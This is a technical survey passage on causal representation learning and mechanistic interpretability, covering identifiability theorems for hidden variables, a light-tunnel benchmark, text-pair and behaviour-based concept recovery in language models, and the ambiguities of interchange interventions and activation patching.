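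Perfect interventions are often unavailable. Ng and colleagues give the example of RNA interference, which alters a gene's activity without removing the influence of its causes. Interventions of this kind are called soft, and *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (Zhang, Squires and colleagues, 2023) studies what they can reveal when the mixing is polynomial.

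In one example, soft interventions don't even reveal the direction of an arrow. Let U₁ and ε be independent Gaussians with variance 1, and let U₂ = U₁ + ε. One intervention adds 1 to U₁ and the other adds 1 to U₂. The hidden variables could instead be V₁ = U₂ and V₂ = U₂ − U₁. V₂ is then the noise ε, and V₁ equals V₂ plus independent noise, so the arrow runs from V₂ to V₁.

| Intervention | Change in U₁ | Change in U₂ | Change in V₁ | Change in V₂ |
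|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 to U₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Add 1 to U₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both models fit all the data, but they place the interventions in opposite causal orders. U₁ influences U₂ in the first model, while V₂ influences V₁ in the second.

Nonlinear causal rules can prevent this. If U₂ = U₁² + ε, an intervention that raises the variance of U₁ raises the average of U₂ + cU₁ by the same amount for every number c, so adding a multiple of U₁ to U₂ can't hide the effect. Zhang and colleagues assume that something similar holds throughout the graph, and prove that one soft intervention per variable then reveals which variables are upstream of which. Under a further assumption about conditional independence, these interventions reveal the exact graph, which soft interventions can't do in general when everything is linear.

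The variables themselves remain ambiguous, as in the linear case, but the effects of combined interventions can still be predicted. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on cells in which biologists had activated one of 105 genes, then used it to predict the effect of activating two at once. Across 112 pairs, the average R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.98 for all 5,000 measured genes and 0.88 for the 20 whose activity changed most. For some pairs, the model predicted the wrong subpopulation of cells.

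Zhang and colleagues' theorem allows several interventions to share a target and can be used to identify which ones do. They reduced the number of hidden variables until the interventions covered all of them, which left seven variables for 105 genes. This seems more plausible than giving every intervention its own variable, as Squires and colleagues did with 83 cancer mutations.

Ng and colleagues relax the assumptions much further. The mixing can be any smooth invertible function, the interventions can be soft, and each can change any number of unknown variables. In return, they need many more datasets. Connect two hidden variables if one directly causes the other or both directly cause a third. If there are E connections, T triangles of connected variables and S variables without effects, the theorem needs at least

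3d + 3E + T − 2S + 1

datasets. For ten variables, this is 56 if they form a chain and 284 if every pair has an arrow. The differences between datasets needn't come from deliberate experiments, since changes over time also count if they alter the causal rules enough. The theorem assumes nonlinear causal rules with Gaussian noise, and it recovers the full graph. A variable may stay mixed with any direct cause that also directly causes all of its effects.

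### Many hidden variables at once

Randomising many variables together reduces the number of experiments for known variables from N − 1 to about log N. In *Beyond identifiability*, Lee, Jin and Aragam prove that about log d experiments are also enough for hidden variables with unknown targets, if everything is linear and each intervention holds its targets at zero. They also need observational data and two further conditions:

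- For every pair of hidden variables, some experiment intervenes on the first but not the second, and another intervenes on the second but not the first.
- The observational data come from two settings with different amounts of noise, and the ratio between the two noise variances is different for every hidden variable.

Four experiments can satisfy the first condition for six variables, A to F:

| Experiment | Held at zero | Free to vary |
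|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | D, E, F |
| 2 | A, D, E | B, C, F |
| 3 | B, D, F | A, C, E |
| 4 | C, E, F | A, B, D |

Each free variable contributes one direction to the measured data, so the data from each experiment fill a three-dimensional space. The spaces from experiments 3 and 4 share a single direction, the one contributed by A. Other intersections give the directions of the remaining variables. The experimenter doesn't need to know the targets beforehand, because the dimensions of these intersections determine them up to the names of the variables.

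Finding the arrows requires the noise ratios. Suppose the noise variance of Z₁ doubles between the two settings and that of Z₂ triples. The variance of a combination of Z₁ and Z₂ that contains only the noise of Z₁ will double, and the variance of one that contains only the noise of Z₂ will triple. The variance of every other combination will grow by a factor between two and three. In the earlier example, the combination that contains only the noise of Z₁ is Z₁ + Z₂, which gives the rule Z₁ = −Z₂ + ε₁. If both noise variances doubled, the variance of every combination would double too, so comparing the settings would not distinguish one combination from another.

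For 1,000 hidden variables, the thirteen-digit labels used for known variables satisfy the first condition, so 13 experiments are enough instead of 1,000. But each label contains six 1s, so the experimenter must hold each variable at zero in six experiments, for a total of 6,000 individual interventions. At most one variable can have a noise ratio of exactly 1, so the second noise setting must change the noise of at least 999 variables, which effectively makes it a further intervention.

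The first condition also means that every hidden variable needs an intervention. When the variables are known and have no hidden common causes, the experimenter can leave one alone and still find the whole graph, because they can measure that variable directly. Leaving out a hidden variable usually prevents full recovery, as the previous section showed. In the linear models of Dadgostari and Nazemi, leaving out two always does.

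Hidden common causes remove the exemption for known variables. *Statistical Inference for Causal Discovery under Selection and Latent Variables* (2026) reaches the same worst-case count when the data may also be limited to certain cases, such as people who went to hospital.

Intervening on several variables at once doesn't always reduce the number of experiments needed. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* allows perfect interventions that leave the target random, and doesn't require a second noise setting. For d variables, its theorem requires d experiments whose sets of targets are linearly independent when written as rows of 0s and 1s. With three variables, experiments on the first and second, the second and third, and the first and third would qualify. If the interventions are soft, the same design recovers only the order of the variables, and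 each variable remains mixed with those upstream of it.

*Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) had already identified hidden variables from fixed-value interventions on several of them at once, also with linear mixing. Lee, Jin and Aragam add a method that also recovers unknown intervention targets and has bounds on its error.

### Pairs, views and time series

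A before-and-after pair is two measurements of the same case, one without an intervention and one with it, with the same noise in both. *Concept Modulation Models* describes a 2022 result by Brehmer and colleagues that recovers hidden variables and their graph from such pairs, even when the interventions are random and unknown. Ahuja and colleagues list it as covering any smooth invertible mixing. The data must still include perfect interventions on every variable, but they don't need two different interventions on each.

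Such pairs are usually hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues note that measuring a cell's gene activity often destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure it again after an intervention. Pairs are easier to get from neural networks, since a researcher can run the same network on a text and on an edited version of that text, provided the edit changes only the intended concept and whatever that concept influences.

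Using several views of the same case, such as photographs of an object from different angles, requires less control. Someone has to know which measurements belong together, and some hidden variables must have the same values in all of them. Such data can identify only these shared variables, which are neither changed between views nor downstream of a change, and may leave them mixed with one another.

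With time series, methods can use the influence of earlier values on later ones instead of deliberate interventions. This is often not enough, so they also use changes in the causal rules over time, interventions with known targets, or recorded actions that each affect only a few variables.

### How much data the methods need

The identifiability theorems assume that the experimenter knows every distribution exactly. Lee, Jin and Aragam also analyze the case of a finite number of measurements, n. Ignoring logarithms, their upper bound on the error in the estimated mixing shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the bound takes four times as many measurements. The only earlier bound they know of, by Acartürk and colleagues in 2024 for single-target interventions, shrinks as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes sixteen times as many. Because these are upper bounds, the comparison doesn't prove that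 experiments with many targets inherently need less data.

A method that needs only a few experiments can still require a lot of data. In the bound for the graph, the weakest arrow that the method is guaranteed to detect has a strength proportional to d/√n, where d is the number of hidden variables and n is the number of measurements, again ignoring logarithms. With 100 hidden variables instead of ten, the method therefore needs about 100 times as many measurements to guarantee finding equally weak arrows. The bounds leave out constants, so they can't be used to calculate how many measurements a particular study would need.

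Varıcı and colleagues found in simulations that nonlinear mixing can lead to many errors in the recovered graph. They used 100 samples for five-variable graphs and 300 for eight-variable graphs, and told the algorithm which interventions formed pairs. The table gives the average number of errors, with ranges for different numbers of measured variables.

| Hidden variables | Average arrows in the true graph | Errors with the exact score | Errors with an estimated score |
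|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.02–0.12 | 4.4–5.1 |
| 8 | 14 | 1.50–1.56 | 10.5–11.9 |

With five variables and an estimated score, the algorithm did about as well as drawing no arrows. The interventions were sufficient in theory, but the algorithm couldn't estimate the score well enough to use them.

### The requirements compared

The table lists how many interventional datasets are enough for d hidden variables. Most of the theorems also need observational data, and Ng and colleagues' count includes every dataset.

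| Mixing | Kind of intervention | Number needed | What the data identify | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, with linear causal rules | Perfect, one target | d | Graph and variables, up to scale | Squires and colleagues |
| Linear, with linear causal rules | Fixed-value, many unknown targets | About log d, plus a second noise setting | Graph and variables, up to scale | Lee, Jin and Aragam |
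| Linear | Perfect, many unknown targets | d, with linearly independent sets of targets | Graph and variables, up to scale | *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* |
| Polynomial | Fixed-value, one target | 1 for each variable of interest | That variable, up to scale and zero point | Ahuja and colleagues |
| Polynomial | Soft, one target | At least 1 per variable | Causal order, or the graph under a further assumption | Zhang and colleagues |
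| General, two hidden variables | Perfect, one target | 2 | Graph and variables, up to stretching | Von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| General | Perfect, in known pairs | 2d | Graph and variables, up to stretching | Von Kügelgen and colleagues |
| General | Perfect, in unknown pairs | 2d | Graph and variables, up to stretching | Varıcı and colleagues |
| General | Fixed-value, one target | Several per variable | Variables, approximately and up to stretching | Ahuja and colleagues |
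| General, with nonlinear causal rules | Soft or perfect, any targets | 3d + 3E + T − 2S + 1 | Graph, and variables mixed with some of their causes | Ng and colleagues |

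## Causal representation learning in practice

Researchers usually test methods for recovering hidden variables on simulated data that meet the methods' assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a physical experiment simple enough that a method meant for real problems ought to pass.

### Five inputs in a light tunnel

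The experiment sends light from red, green and blue LEDs through two rotating polarising filters to a camera. Its five inputs are the brightness of each colour and the filter angles θ₁ and θ₂. The researchers set these inputs, so they know the true values of the variables that a method has to recover from images and sensor readings.

The mixing is well understood. Pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of the LEDs, except where the camera is overexposed. The filters scale the light by a factor proportional to cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀, where β₀ is a small constant for light that leaks through crossed filters. This factor depends only on the difference between the angles, but reflections off the filter frames reveal each angle separately. A network trained on images labelled with the correct inputs could recover all five from new images, so the images contain the necessary information.

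Gamella and colleagues tested one method from each of three families:

- **Contrastive learning**, which Buchholz and colleagues published in 2023, uses observational data and one intervention on each hidden variable. It received 10,000 images from each of these six settings.
- **Multiview learning**, a 2024 method by Yao and colleagues, compares different measurements of the same case and should recover the inputs that affect both.
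- **CITRIS**, from 2022, uses time series together with a record of which input, if any, the experimenter intervened on at each step.

They also ran each method on data from a noiseless simulator that used formulas for the sensors and a small neural network for the images. The table gives average scores over five training runs for two of the methods.

| Method and measure | Perfect score | Real data | Simulated data |
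|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive: correlation with the true inputs | 1 | 0.285 | 0.891 |
| Contrastive: errors in the causal graph | 0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| CITRIS: R² between recovered variables and their own inputs | 1 | 0.092 | 0.120 |
| CITRIS: highest R² with a different input | 0 | 0.620 | 0.636 |

The contrastive method worked fairly well on the simulated data but failed on the real data. The main difference was noise from the flickering LEDs and the sensors, so Gamella and colleagues conclude that the method is very sensitive to noise in the mixing. CITRIS failed on both datasets, although its theory allows for noise and it had the correct intervention targets.

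The multiview method's one success was recovering the three colours by comparing the images with measurements of the LEDs' electrical current and light. It did so even though different colour settings can produce similar measurements, which violates one of its assumptions. It failed to recover the filter angles by comparing the images with readings from the angle sensors, which report the angles almost directly. The part of the method that processed the sensor readings learned the angles, but the part that processed the images did not. A network with the same architecture could find them when trained with labels. The results were similar on simulated data, so noise doesn't explain the failure.

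These failures don't contradict the theorems, which assume unlimited data and perfect training. Gamella and colleagues ran the original code, searched over training settings and reproduced earlier results on simulated data before turning to the tunnel. They also generated the inputs from the kind of causal model that each method assumes, so the tunnel tests only the assumptions about mixing. But they tested only three methods and favoured those with available code. For CITRIS, they left out a step that the original study used to choose between trained models, because it requires the true variables.

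After discussions with Francesco Locatello and colleagues, the researchers corrected a statement about the multiview score and clarified that different inputs do produce different images. The corrected paper still concludes that all three methods failed to recover the inputs consistently.

Causal discovery has done better on light-tunnel data when the variables are given. *CDFM* (2026) reports strong results from a model that was trained entirely on simulated data and had to find the causal graph of the measured variables. This suggests that recovering the variables is a large part of the difficulty.

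Later work has also made some progress with hidden variables. In *Intervening to learn and compose causally disentangled representations*, Markham, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) add a module to a generative model that changes its structure during training to imitate interventions. They report that the model can combine the concepts it learns to generate new kinds of examples, on both real and simulated data. This is useful, but it doesn't test whether the model can recover known physical inputs. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides realistic simulated images with known causal variables, which allow recovery to be tested on more complex scenes.

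### Text pairs in place of interventions

Methods for language models need a substitute for interventions on concepts, because nobody knows in advance which directions in activation space to change. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs of texts that differ in several unknown concepts. Both texts might describe a round frame, but one frame is pretty, pink and matte while the other is ugly, grey and metallic.

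The method assumes that the activation vector is a linear function of the concepts, z = Ac. Subtracting the vectors for the two texts removes every concept they share and leaves

δz = Aδc

where δc lists the changes in the concepts. A linear encoder r turns δz into a list of estimated changes, and a linear decoder q rebuilds δz from the list. Training minimises the reconstruction error ‖δz − q(r(δz))‖² while limiting the average number of nonzero changes. In practice, the limit applies to the sum of their absolute values, which is easier to optimise.

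Under its assumptions, the method recovers the changing concepts up to order and scale. The activation vector needs at least as many dimensions as there are changing concepts, but the total number of concepts in the language can be much larger. The pairs must also vary enough that, for each concept, the pairs in which it stays fixed together include changes in all the other concepts.

### When sentiment and topic change together

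The earlier example of sentiment s and topic t shows why this condition matters. Two neurons have activations a = s + t and b = s − t. The table lists how many nonzero numbers are needed to describe a difference between two texts with the concepts and with the neurons.

| Concepts that differ | Change in (s, t) | Change in (a, b) | Nonzero numbers, concepts | Nonzero numbers, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
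| Sentiment | (2, 0) | (2, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Topic | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | 1 | 2 |
| Both | (1, 2) | (3, −1) | 2 | 2 |

If the data include all three kinds of pair, sentiment and topic give the sparser description, so the method can find them. If both concepts change in every pair, the two descriptions are equally sparse, and more such pairs don't help.

Suppose topic also always changes by twice as much as sentiment. Every difference is then a multiple of (3, −1), so the data contain only that one direction, and steering along it changes both concepts. No method can separate them using these pairs, because they always change in the same ratio. If the sizes of the two changes instead varied independently and weren't Gaussian, independent component analysis could separate the concepts, but it would rely on independence instead of sparsity.

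Adding pairs in which only sentiment changes determines the direction for sentiment, but the direction for topic can still contain any amount of sentiment. With two concepts, the method therefore needs some pairs that change only sentiment and some that change only topic. With three concepts, such as sentiment, topic and length, pairs that each change two concepts can be enough, as long as all three combinations occur.

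### How well the text-pair method works

Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues tested the method on final-layer activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The table gives some of the Gemma results as the average correlation between learned features and concept labels, where 1 is perfect. Unlike the sparse shift autoencoder and the GemmaScope SAEs, the linear probes had access to the labels.

| Data | Sparse shift autoencoder | GemmaScope | Linear probe |
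|---|---|---|---|
| Words, up to two concepts changing | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Words, two correlated concepts changing one at a time | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The new method's biggest advantage was on correlated concepts in simple word pairs, where the data closely match the theory. On refusal, its lead over GemmaScope was smaller than the variation between its training runs. The probes did best on all four real datasets, so labels are still valuable when available.

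The researchers also compared steering vectors with the actual change in activations between held-out texts that differed in one concept. A vector for changing English to French, learned from words about occupations, also worked on words for household objects. Higher correlations usually went with more accurate steering, but when the autoencoder had more features than there were changing concepts, the correlation fell substantially while steering became more accurate.

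Most of this evidence comes from existing datasets of contrasting texts. The theory also allows pairs of texts drawn at random from an ordinary collection, as long as they vary in the required way. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues describe the experiments as preliminary and don't claim their method is generally better than SAEs.

### Using differences in behaviour

A language model's answers can provide another substitute for interventions. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that classifies biographies by whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It answers yes for high-paying occupations and no for low-paying ones. For occupations in between, it answers yes more often for men. These answers divide the biographies into four groups, and moving between the two middle groups requires changing only the concept of gender.

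The method assumes that for each concept there is a pair of groups that meets two conditions. Replacing the concept's value with one from the other group sometimes changes the behaviour to that of the other group, and replacing any other single concept never does. These replacements are interventions in an assumed model of the concepts, and the method does not edit any text or activations during training.

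The method compresses activations into a few numbers z and trains them to predict the behaviour group c, assuming that

P(c | z) ∝ exp(w_c · z)

where w_c is a list of weights for that group. For each pair of groups, it also looks for two examples whose values of z differ in only one coordinate. Goyal and colleagues prove that this recovers the concepts up to order and scale if the assumptions hold.

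The experiment used real biographies with simulated salary judgements, so gender and occupation were known to determine the answers. With activations from Llama-3.1-8B, the method's average correlation with the true concepts was 0.81. It was 0.54 without the requirement that examples differ in one coordinate, and 0.51 for the two SAE features that best predicted the answers. The SAE comparison is uneven because SAEs aren't trained on the behaviour. Because the judgements were simulated, the experiment can't show which concepts Llama would use to make them.

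A second test used Llama's tendency to refuse requests. The method separated harmful, harmless and "pseudo-harmful" prompts (which look harmful but aren't) along two dimensions, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as harmfulness and topic. This interpretation is plausible, but the true concepts aren't known, so it can't be checked against them.

### Learning from recordings alone

Two other methods use no interventions or text pairs during training. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use the order of the tokens. With a lag of one token, their model is

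zₜ = Bzₜ₋₁ + Mzₜ + εₜ

where zₜ lists the concepts at token t, B gives the influence of earlier concepts, M gives the influences among concepts at the same token, and εₜ is independent noise. The measured activations are a linear mixture of zₜ. If the influences are sparse and the past changes the distribution of the concepts in enough different ways, the data determine the concepts up to order and scale. Recovering the full graph also requires any two directly connected concepts at the same token to have different causes among the earlier concepts.

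The linear form makes the method practical at the size of a language model. On simulated data with 128 to 1,024 dimensions, the correlation between the recovered and true variables stayed at about 0.9. An earlier nonlinear method ran out of memory above 200 dimensions.

Song, Sun and colleagues then trained the model on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M. In legal texts, the model learned an arrow from a feature for "appeals" to one for "affirmed", which often appears later when a court upholds a decision. To measure how clearly such arrows stood out, they divided an arrow's weight by the standard deviation of all the weights. The result was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression on ordinary SAE features.

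This shows that the method can find regular patterns in text, but the arrow does not necessarily represent an influence inside Pythia. All the features come from one layer, as in the graphs that Meherab and colleagues fitted to GPT-2 features, so earlier layers and the text can produce the whole relationship. The main examples also use 3,072 features for 768-dimensional activations, whereas the theory assumes that the mixing of features into activations is invertible.

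*Concept Component Analysis* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) starts from how language models learn to predict the next token and proves that, under certain conditions, an activation vector is approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of concepts given the text. For example, if a text makes positive sentiment 90% likely and negative sentiment 10% likely, their log-probabilities are −0.11 and −2.30. The approximation requires that the text leave little uncertainty about the concepts overall and that the distribution of concepts vary little from one next token to another.

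This result describes the mixture but doesn't determine how to undo it. Liu and colleagues therefore add a preference for solutions in which few concepts are likely. They apply it to the probabilities instead of the log-probabilities, because a log-probability of zero means a concept is certain to be present. The answer is then unique only under further assumptions about sparsity, and they acknowledge that real data may allow several equally good solutions.

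The new features were tested, but not trained, on 27 counterfactual text pairs, each differing in one concept. Their correlations with estimates from supervised classifiers were about 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.60 to 0.70 for SAE features. Across 113 classification tasks with few training examples, the new features often did better than SAE features, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

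### Whether a variable someone can change is hidden

Many of the theorems require an intervention on every hidden variable. Welch and colleagues object that a variable someone can change directly is hardly hidden. One reply is that people can often change things they can't measure. A drug might alter a process inside a cell even if the biologist who adds it doesn't know which process. Several of the theorems allow for this, since they don't require the experimenter to know which variables the intervention changes.

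This answers only part of the objection, because the biologist may still have to assume that the drug changes only one process, which is hard to check without knowing what the processes are. In the light tunnel, the researchers could change one input at a time because they had built the controls for it.

In a language model, a concept can be hidden because nobody has thought of it or because nobody knows how the network represents it. For example, someone who edits a review to make it more positive already knows about sentiment but may not know how the network represents it. Such interventions on the text can help find the representation, but only for concepts that someone has thought of. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues avoid this restriction by allowing pairs that differ in unknown concepts, and Goyal and colleagues avoid it by starting from behaviour. Both methods make assumptions about how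 those concepts vary, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their own assumption is hard to verify.

### Whether the right variables predict the effects of actions

A method can recover a unique set of variables and still give wrong predictions about what will happen when someone acts. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, explain why with a simplified example about cholesterol. Let L and H be independent levels of two kinds of cholesterol, each with mean 0 and variance 1. A heart-disease score D and total cholesterol T are

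D = 2L − H + ε

T = L + H

In observational data, people whose total cholesterol is one unit higher have a heart-disease score that is half a unit higher on average. A causal model with an arrow from T to D fits these data and predicts that raising T by one unit will raise D by half a unit. But someone can raise T in different ways:

| Action | Change in T | Change in D |
|---|---|---|
| Raise L by 1 | 1 | 2 |
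| Raise H by 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Raise each by ½ | 1 | ½ |

The model is right only about the last action. Defending it by saying that the other two aren't proper interventions on total cholesterol would be circular. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that if an action counts as an intervention exactly when its result matches the model's prediction, then every model that fits the observational data passes the test, so no experiment could show that such a model is wrong.

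The same problem affects hidden variables. Suppose a method learns hidden variables from interventions that each change one of them, and a theorem guarantees that it has found the right ones. If someone later takes an action that changes two variables but treats it as an intervention on only the first, the model may predict the wrong result. The theorem covers the data used for learning, so reliable predictions require a further assumption about later actions.

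Jørgensen and colleagues propose deciding in advance which actions count as which interventions. One option is to treat any action that sets a variable in the intended way as an intervention on that variable, and to reject the model if side effects on other variables make its prediction wrong. If every possible action changes only one variable, recovering the variables up to reordering and stretching is enough to predict the effects. Another option is to count only the simplest action that produces the intended change, but this requires agreement on what "simplest" means.

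Developers might try to make a language model more honest by training it on human feedback or on a written set of principles. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that there is no shared understanding of whether these are the same intervention. Each could also change other traits, such as how often the model refuses requests.

Steering is easier to specify, since a researcher can state exactly which vector to add, where and how strongly, but it still isn't obvious which concepts the vector changes. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues test this on held-out text pairs by checking whether a steering vector matches the effect of changing one concept in the text. However, a match in the final layer's activations doesn't guarantee that steering and editing the text will have the same effect on everything the model then writes.

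## What stays ambiguous after intervening

Even after many interventions on a network, several explanations of it may fit all the results. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that researchers who have a network's weights already know every low-level causal fact about it, but lack a simpler account of how it does its task that a person can follow. To test such an account using causal abstraction, a researcher writes it as an algorithm, intervenes on the algorithm and the network in matching ways, and checks whether the two respond alike.

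### Swapping a value into a sum

A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab explains the method with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two numbers, then adds the third to that intermediate sum. On [1, 3, 5], this algorithm computes an intermediate sum of 4 and outputs 9. On [4, 5, 6], it computes an intermediate sum of 9 and outputs 15. Replacing the 4 in the first run with the 9 from the second run changes the first run's output to 9 + 5 = 14.

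Suppose a researcher suspects that one hidden neuron holds the intermediate sum. To test this, the researcher copies that neuron's value from the run on [4, 5, 6] into the run on [1, 3, 5] and checks whether the network outputs 14. This is an interchange intervention, which uses patching to test whether a network implements a given algorithm. Interchange accuracy is the share of tested input pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the algorithm's.

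Swaps can distinguish algorithms that always give the same answers. If the neuron held the sum of the last two numbers instead, the swap would produce 1 + 11 = 12.

They can also confirm several algorithms at once. Suppose the three hidden neurons simply copy the three inputs, and the output neuron adds them up:

| Neurons copied from the run on [4, 5, 6] | Output | Algorithm that predicts this output |
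|---|---|---|
| First and second | 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 | Add the first two numbers, then the third |
| Second and third | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 | Add the last two numbers, then the first |

Both algorithms have an interchange accuracy of 100% on all inputs. Each correctly predicts what happens when someone changes a particular pair of neurons together. But the network adds all three numbers in one step, without computing either intermediate sum.

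An accuracy below 100% is harder to interpret, because it doesn't show where the explanation fails. For example, in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to evaluate "(A and B) or C", with each of the three statements true half the time. At one location in the network, swaps matched the hypothesis "this location holds the final answer" for about 78% of pairs. A location that held only C would score 81%, since C matches the final answer whenever "A and B" is false.

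Li and colleagues found the problem by looking for a large group of inputs within which at least 98% of pairs could be swapped successfully. "A and B" was false for every input in that group, so they concluded that it was a missing variable. They recovered the rest of the algorithm by repeating the procedure.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts the explanations of networks small enough to search exhaustively. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute XOR in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

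They searched in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They ran every possible part of the network on its own and found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit with a logic gate that fitted its activations. There were 535.8 labellings per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.
- **Algorithm first.** They took two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. They found 159 alignments with an interchange accuracy of 100%, including some for each algorithm.

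Interventions therefore failed to settle which algorithm the network used or where it was. Larger networks had far more explanations:

| Median number of explanations | Two neurons per hidden layer | Five neurons per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled circuits | 38 | 910,000 |
| Perfect alignments | 8 | 3,700 |

These medians leave out networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one labelled circuit.

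Training a network on several tasks reduced the ambiguity. When networks with three neurons per hidden layer learned several logic gates in parallel, the number of explanations fell as the number of gates rose to four, then showed no clear change. A likely reason for the fall is that a network that learns more gates has less spare capacity. Noise in the training data reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of labelled ones.

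The totals overstate how much the explanations differ. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by a single connection, and XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are few observations that could rule a circuit out. The search also tests only whether a circuit works on its own, not whether the rest of the network matters. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in a larger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones, but they searched only its last few layers, which are about as small as the XOR network.

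Some researchers doubt that preferring simple explanations would resolve the ambiguity, since this could rule out an entirely different explanation merely for using one more neuron. Applying causal abstraction more strictly might help more, because the full theory requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, whereas interchange accuracy tests only the parts matched to the algorithm.

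### Alignment maps that can match anything

A concept may be spread over many neurons, so researchers often rewrite activations in new coordinates before swapping them. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a rotation of activation space so that swapping a few of the new coordinates changes the output as the algorithm predicts. A rotation can find only variables that the network represents linearly, and there is evidence that networks represent some concepts nonlinearly. An obvious extension allows any invertible map instead of only rotations.

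Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this makes the test meaningless. If the map is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinitely long, as texts do.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- Every layer has at least one activation that leads to each possible output.
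- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In a network that adds three numbers, a swap might combine some coordinates of the mapped activation for [1, 3, 5] with others from [4, 5, 6]. This combination need not come from any single input, so an unrestricted map can turn it back into any activation. One map can make the network output 14, and another can make it output 12. In both cases the map performs the computation that the algorithm was supposed to describe.

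Trained maps can do this in practice. Sutter and colleagues used the name-completion task and Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. A non-linear map reached 100% interchange accuracy in models with random weights, which can't do the task at all, so the problem extends beyond the networks the theorem covers. In the 410-million-parameter model, a sufficiently complex map gave near-perfect accuracy throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps.

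Restricting the test to linear maps makes it informative again. Their accuracy rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, so a high score at least distinguished trained models from random ones. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network did on the task, which suggests that they can also learn part of the task. Testing on new inputs is another safeguard, since the non-linear map's accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing.

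They give no general rule for how complex a map should be, and recommend linear maps only when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant variables linearly. Theorems about hidden variables have the same problem, since they also require restrictions on the mixing function that the data may not justify.

### Patches that wake a dormant pathway

Even a linear patch can produce the expected output for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that returns its input x. It has three hidden neurons and one output:

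h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The first neuron is disconnected, since it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, since it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed. Only the third carries x to the output. The table shows the results of patching activations from a run on input 3 into a run on input 1. Each row patches a single direction in the space of hidden activations.

| Direction patched | Hidden activations | Output |
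|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First neuron | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| First plus second | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| First minus second | (2, −1, 1) | −1 |

Patching along the "first plus second" direction works exactly as well as patching the third neuron. The first neuron differs between the two runs, and the patch transfers half of that difference to the second neuron, which affects the output.

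Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for a single direction that carries the order of the two names in the name-completion task. They searched the multilayer perceptron in layer 8, which earlier work had found unimportant for this task, and separately searched the residual stream after that layer. They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name each patch removed, so a value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

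| Location | Everything patched | Learned direction | Learned direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

A useful test is to remove the disconnected part of a direction, which the weights that read the activation ignore. The direction in the multilayer perceptron then lost most of its effect, as expected if the patch was activating a dormant pathway. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect, which supports the claim that the model uses it. Makelov and colleagues argue that dormant pathways can also explain why editing a fact in a network sometimes works at a location where the network doesn't store that fact.

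*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that intuitive and desirable explanations can also count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their patches. The small network gives the first point some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can give "first plus second" the role of the third neuron, so the distinction depends on the choice of coordinates. They argue that real transformers are different because the rotation would have to mix separate components.

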